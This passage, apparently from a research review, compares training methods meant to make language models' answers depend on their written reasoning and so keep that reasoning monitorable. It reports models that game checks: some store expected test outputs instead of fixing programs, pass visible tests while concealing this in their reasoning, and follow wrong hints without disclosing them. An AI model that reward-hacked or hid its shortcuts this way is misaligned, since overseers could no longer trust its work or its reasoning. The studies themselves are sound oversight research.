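Training alone improved results on the two tests that resemble the training examples. The effect of a swapped question fell by about two fifths, and the counterfactual score rose from 0.972 to 0.998. Results on the other tests barely changed. Dots changed the answer to 14.0% of questions, up from 13.6%, a difference of two questions in 500.

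Before counterfactual training, the model already followed a counterfactual chain nearly every time, but it rarely needed a chain to answer. Training made it follow the steps even more reliably when they conflicted with the prompt. The model could still answer without the steps, and no loss of this kind could be expected to prevent that on easy science questions.

FRODO looks better in this table, but its results depend on the model. On the same dataset with Qwen3-8B, the dots score fell from 0.470 to 0.074, the effect of a swapped question rose from 0.382 to 0.466, and accuracy dropped from 91.8% to 87.6%. These figures come from a competing method's paper, so they call for some caution, but they suggest that a preference objective built around counterfactuals can either increase or decrease how much answers depend on the reasoning.

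### Blocking the direct path

The mask in *CASE* sets the model's attention to the question to zero in every layer while the model writes its answer. It does not change the model's weights. The answer tokens can still attend to the reasoning steps, which the model wrote while it could attend to the question.

This produced most of the improvement, but part of it follows from the design. When the answer can't draw on the question and the steps are only dots, the model has little to use except the answer options, which the mask leaves visible. Random guessing among four options would change about 75% of answers, and the combined method changed 62%. The agreement beyond chance could come from clues in the options or from the dots themselves, since the internal states there can still carry information from the question.

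The mask works to the extent that it hides what the model needs to answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it has to leave the statement being judged visible, and swapping the question affected answers more with the full method than without it, for both Llama (0.480 against 0.382) and Qwen3-8B (0.366 against 0.198).

The full method kept average accuracy at 74.9% across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, about the same as the strongest competing method in each. Llama trained with it on StrategyQA scored 0.614 on ARC-Easy under *CASE*, which combines the four tests into one score. An untrained Llama scored 0.165 without the mask and 0.627 with it. The mask transfers because the researchers can switch it on for any task, so these results give no evidence that the model learned a general habit of using its steps.

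Jia and colleagues instead blocked the direct path during training and left the finished model unrestricted, so any benefit had to be learned. Their methods use reinforcement learning with a single automatically checked reward. The model writes its responses as usual, and only the calculation that updates the weights changes. They tried four versions:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the update is calculated.
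- The gradient mask leaves that attention in place but prevents the update from strengthening it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight changes.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to cope with the disturbance. The disturbance is δ = ε × sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ε sets the size.

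In the arithmetic experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model saw a hint with each problem, supposedly a professor's guess, that was right 75% of the time, so it could reach about 75% accuracy without doing any arithmetic. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hint even when the hint was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. Under all four modified versions, the model mentioned the hint much more often. Accuracy still levelled off near 75% for most of them, but CoT Gradient gave clearly more right answers when the hint was wrong.

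Mentioning a hint is a form of disclosure, so the researchers also tested dependence by editing the text. They changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the written reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

index = (shift from editing the reasoning − shift from editing the prompt) / (sum of the two shifts)

If editing the reasoning moves the probabilities by 0.6 and editing the prompt moves them by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A negative value means the prompt has more influence than the reasoning. The index became increasingly negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks. FACT improved it less evenly.

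This is the cleanest available comparison of objectives, because the reward, the task and the way the model generates responses were all the same. It shows that ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the direct path from prompt to answer partly because nothing prevents its updates from doing so. However, the hint made that path unusually easy to strengthen, so the effect may be smaller when the prompt contains no such shortcut.

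The gradient mask failed on a harder task, in which Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing a few visible tests. Under every method, the models increasingly wrote programs that stored the expected results for those tests instead of solving the problem. The written reasoning usually revealed this under CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but almost never under the gradient mask or ordinary training.

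This may be because the gradient mask still lets information from the prompt reach the answer tokens during the update. Later computations at those positions can learn to use it, even though the update doesn't strengthen the attention that delivers it. The update mask removes the information, and CoT Gradient prevents direct learning at the answer positions. Jia and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

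The researchers tested transfer by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 mathematics problems without hints and then testing it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on ordinary problems. By their gradient-based measures, it also made the answer more sensitive to the reasoning and less sensitive to the prompt. But the model trained with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as the ordinarily trained one. Its reasoning continued to show the hint's influence, though, while the other model's reasoning showed it less and less as training went on. The masks required too much computing power for this experiment, because their requirements grow with the square of the text's length.

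### A reward for dependence

A more direct approach is to pay the model when its reasoning makes a difference. *Why2Speak* tried this with Qwen3-8B on a task in which an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The reward is

r = (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway changes the decision, and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong decision earns nothing, a right one earns 1, and a right one that depends on the rest of the reasoning earns 1.3.

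The bonus looks small, but GRPO compares responses within a group. Suppose all eight responses are right and two of them earn the bonus. The mean reward is 1.075 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the advantages are

- with the bonus: (1.3 − 1.075) / 0.13 = 1.73
- without it: (1 − 1.075) / 0.13 = −0.58

These advantages are the same as if two responses had been right and six wrong. So once a model reliably makes the right decision, training discourages correct responses that don't earn the bonus. A smaller bonus would have the same effect, because the division cancels its size.

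A model can earn the bonus with poor reasoning. Suppose a group has agreed that a deadline is Friday when it is really Thursday, and the model must decide whether to speak up. In one response, the model notes the mistake in the first sentence, confirms that nobody has noticed, and decides to speak. The first half of this response still contains the mistake, so cutting the second half doesn't change the decision, and the reward is 1. In another response, the model starts by saying that everyone agrees and there is no need to interrupt, then mentions the deadline in the last sentence and decides to speak. Cutting the second half of this response would change the decision to silence, so it earns 1.3 even though its reasoning is more fragile and less well organised.

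The bonus can also depend on the form of the text. Without any reasoning, the base model spoke in 98.9% of the situations where it should have stayed silent, and disrupting its reasoning pushed it towards speaking. A correct decision to stay silent could therefore earn the bonus whatever the reasoning contained, while a correct decision to speak rarely could.

To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of its form, the researchers compared two edits that the training reward did not use. Cutting the base model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference, 0.126, is how much more often the model kept its original decision with the first half of its real reasoning than with filler. The table gives this difference after training, with means calculated from the published figures.

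| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Right decisions and dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

Rewarding dependence on the content of the reasoning gave higher mean dependence than rewarding accuracy alone, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference. All six runs ended with less dependence than the base model, so the added reward did not raise dependence, though it may have slowed a decline that ordinary reinforcement learning causes. Decision quality also changed little. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives speaking and silence equal weight, the base model scored 0.536, the accuracy-trained model 0.520 and the dependence-trained model 0.500, and these differences are within the variation between runs.

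The experiment was also a weak test of the idea. In the original training setup, the responses within about 15 of every 16 groups received equal rewards, so those groups provided no training signal. A later run with more varied responses reduced this to 3 in 16 without improving the decisions, but it was used to test performance, not the dependence reward. The researchers recommend rewarding only the part of the effect that remains after a comparison with filler.

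*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes a reward for individual steps, called LC-CoSR, with a mathematical bound meant to keep training stable. Its main result is an average reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for two competing methods. This shows that training improved the reward it was optimising, but the *Why2Speak* results suggest that isn't enough. The rigidity paper also found that prompting did little to make answers depend on the steps. When told to explain why each step was necessary, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

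### Information shared by the reasoning and the output

Cutting or replacing text creates chains that the model would not have written. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid this by comparing the model's own chains with each other. They sample several responses to one prompt and ask how much better each output fits its own chain than the chains of the others:

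reward = [log p(Y | Z, X) − log (average of p(Y | Z, X) over all the chains in the group)] / length of Y

The bracket's average over many responses estimates the mutual information between steps and output, given the prompt. Suppose a model answers the triangle question four times and has memorised the answer, 30, so that 30 has a probability of 90% after every chain. The reward is then log(0.9/0.9) = 0, even for a good derivation, because the model would be just as likely to answer 30 after any other text.

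Now suppose the model does use its steps. Three chains give the hypotenuse as 13 and lead to the answer 30, and one gives it as 16 and leads to 33. The model assigns each answer a probability of 90% after a chain that supports it and 10% after a chain that doesn't.

- For 30, the average is (3 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7, so the reward is log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25.
- For 33, the average is (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10.

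The wrong response gets a higher reward because it is rarer. The reward does not depend on correctness, and a model that always reaches the right answer can get no reward on a question with a one-word answer, no matter how much it relies on its reasoning steps. Longer outputs, such as programs, can vary more between chains of reasoning.

Two features limit the damage. First, the method caps rewards at the 75th percentile of their group, so training concentrates on the least informative chains. In this example, the cap removes most of the advantage of 33. Second, a penalty applies when the probability of an output after a given chain moves too far from its original value, as measured by the χ² divergence against a set budget. The reward adjusts only the chain-of-thought tokens, and the penalty adjusts only the output tokens. This is meant to change what the model writes in its reasoning while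 preserving how it gets from the reasoning to the output.

An experiment on short Python problems suggests this is what happened. The starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to pass the visible tests without solving the problem and not to mention this in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues swapped chains of reasoning between this model and its retrained versions, then measured the share of programs that passed all tests, including hidden ones.

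| Source of the chain | Program by the starting model | Program by the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Retrained model | 47.6% | 48.2% |

The results depended heavily on the source of the chain and hardly at all on the model that read it, as in Dalton's experiment on addition. The swap also intervenes on the reasoning, and it shows that the models depended strongly on the chains both before and after retraining. Without the χ² penalty, the retrained models solved only 20.7% of the problems on average, and the result varied widely between runs.

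The researchers tested dependence with a measure that differs from the reward. They sampled many continuations after each part of a chain and called a passage consequential if adding it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. The table shows the share of chains with at least one such passage, using the larger of two χ² budgets for the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

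| Model and task | Before | After | Sentences per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 41.9% | 45.5% | 71 → 115 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained to write short chains, GPQA Diamond | 37.4% | 41.9% | 24 → 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements | 15.0% | 18.0% | 33 → 61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ethical judgements with a biasing cue | 24.0% | 32.0% | 35 → 78 |

All the changes are in the expected direction, but the 95% intervals before and after overlap in every row. The gain for the shortened chains is nine more chains out of 198. Longer chains also have more chances to contain a consequential passage. The share of passages that were consequential rose only for the shortened model, from 26.4% to 30.7%, and fell in the other three rows. So the objective may restore some dependence that earlier training removed, but the evidence that it raises dependence in an ordinary model is weak.

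The new objective reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. Training for short chains had cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the new objective raised it to 64.2%. When applied to the original model, the objective raised AIME accuracy to 80.8% and lowered GPQA accuracy from 50.4% to 49.6%.

Training transferred better for the readability of the reasoning than for any causal measure. A judge model rated how understandable and complete each chain was, and shortening the reasoning had lowered this rating. Training on GPQA questions recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA, 42% on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro and 24% on the AIME, while keeping at least 72% of the reduction in length.

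### Training the model to say what influenced it

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that classified the causal structures, pursued a related goal in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They added something to each prompt, such as a suggested answer, an extra fact or pressure to deceive, and trained the model to state what role the addition played. They compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation.

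For supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model received private guidance on describing the addition's role, and its responses became the training data. For distillation, the model wrote its own responses, and the guided copy supplied target probabilities for each token of the reasoning. For reinforcement learning, another model judged the answer and the reasoning separately and set the reward:

| | Reasoning credits the addition | Reasoning doesn't credit it |
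|---|---|---|
| Answer does what the addition encourages | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't | −2 | 0 |

This reward penalises answers that contradict the reasoning. But a model that decides first and then cites the addition still earns the full 4 points, whether or not the citation affected its answer. Openly following a wrong suggestion also earns 4 points, while ignoring it earns 0, so training could strengthen the influence of the prompt that other methods try to suppress.

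The researchers tested the models on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark, with three monitors (models that read the reasoning) that had not been used in the training. Their score accounts for answers that would have been the same without the addition. For example, if the encouraged answer appears 80% of the time with the addition and 20% without it, the addition caused at least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 75% of the encouraged answers given with it. If a monitor detects the influence in 60% of all the encouraged answers given with the addition, its detection rate for the caused ones is at most 0.60/0.75 = 80% and at least (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75 = 47%. The score multiplies one of these bounds by the share of other responses in which the monitor correctly reports no influence.

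The next table gives the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with the upper bound first. Each score is a simple mean over the three monitors.

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68 / 63 | 76 / 71 | 74 / 71 | 75 / 69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 63 | 70 / 67 | 70 / 65 | 70 / 65 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 46 / 37 | 59 / 46 | 66 / 53 | 53 / 42 |

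All three methods helped on average, and the gains carried over to new tasks and new monitors. The table isn't a fair basis for ranking the methods, because the researchers put more effort into tuning supervised fine-tuning and ran it for four passes over its data, but ran the others for only one. The scores measure only detection, so they don't show whether the training reduced task accuracy.

The scores also don't measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Fu, Li and colleagues didn't edit the reasoning, and they state that higher scores don't establish greater faithfulness. In one example, they asked Qwen3.5-9B how to advertise an app that secretly collects user data, and told it that downloads may suffer if the advertisement doesn't stress privacy. Before training, the model wrote that it must refuse to put downloads ahead of honesty, then recommended promoting privacy anyway.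 After each kind of training, it made the same recommendation, but its reasoning no longer contradicted it, because the model now wrote that the pressure for downloads called for promoting privacy. Only editing the new reasoning could show whether the recommendation had come to depend on it.
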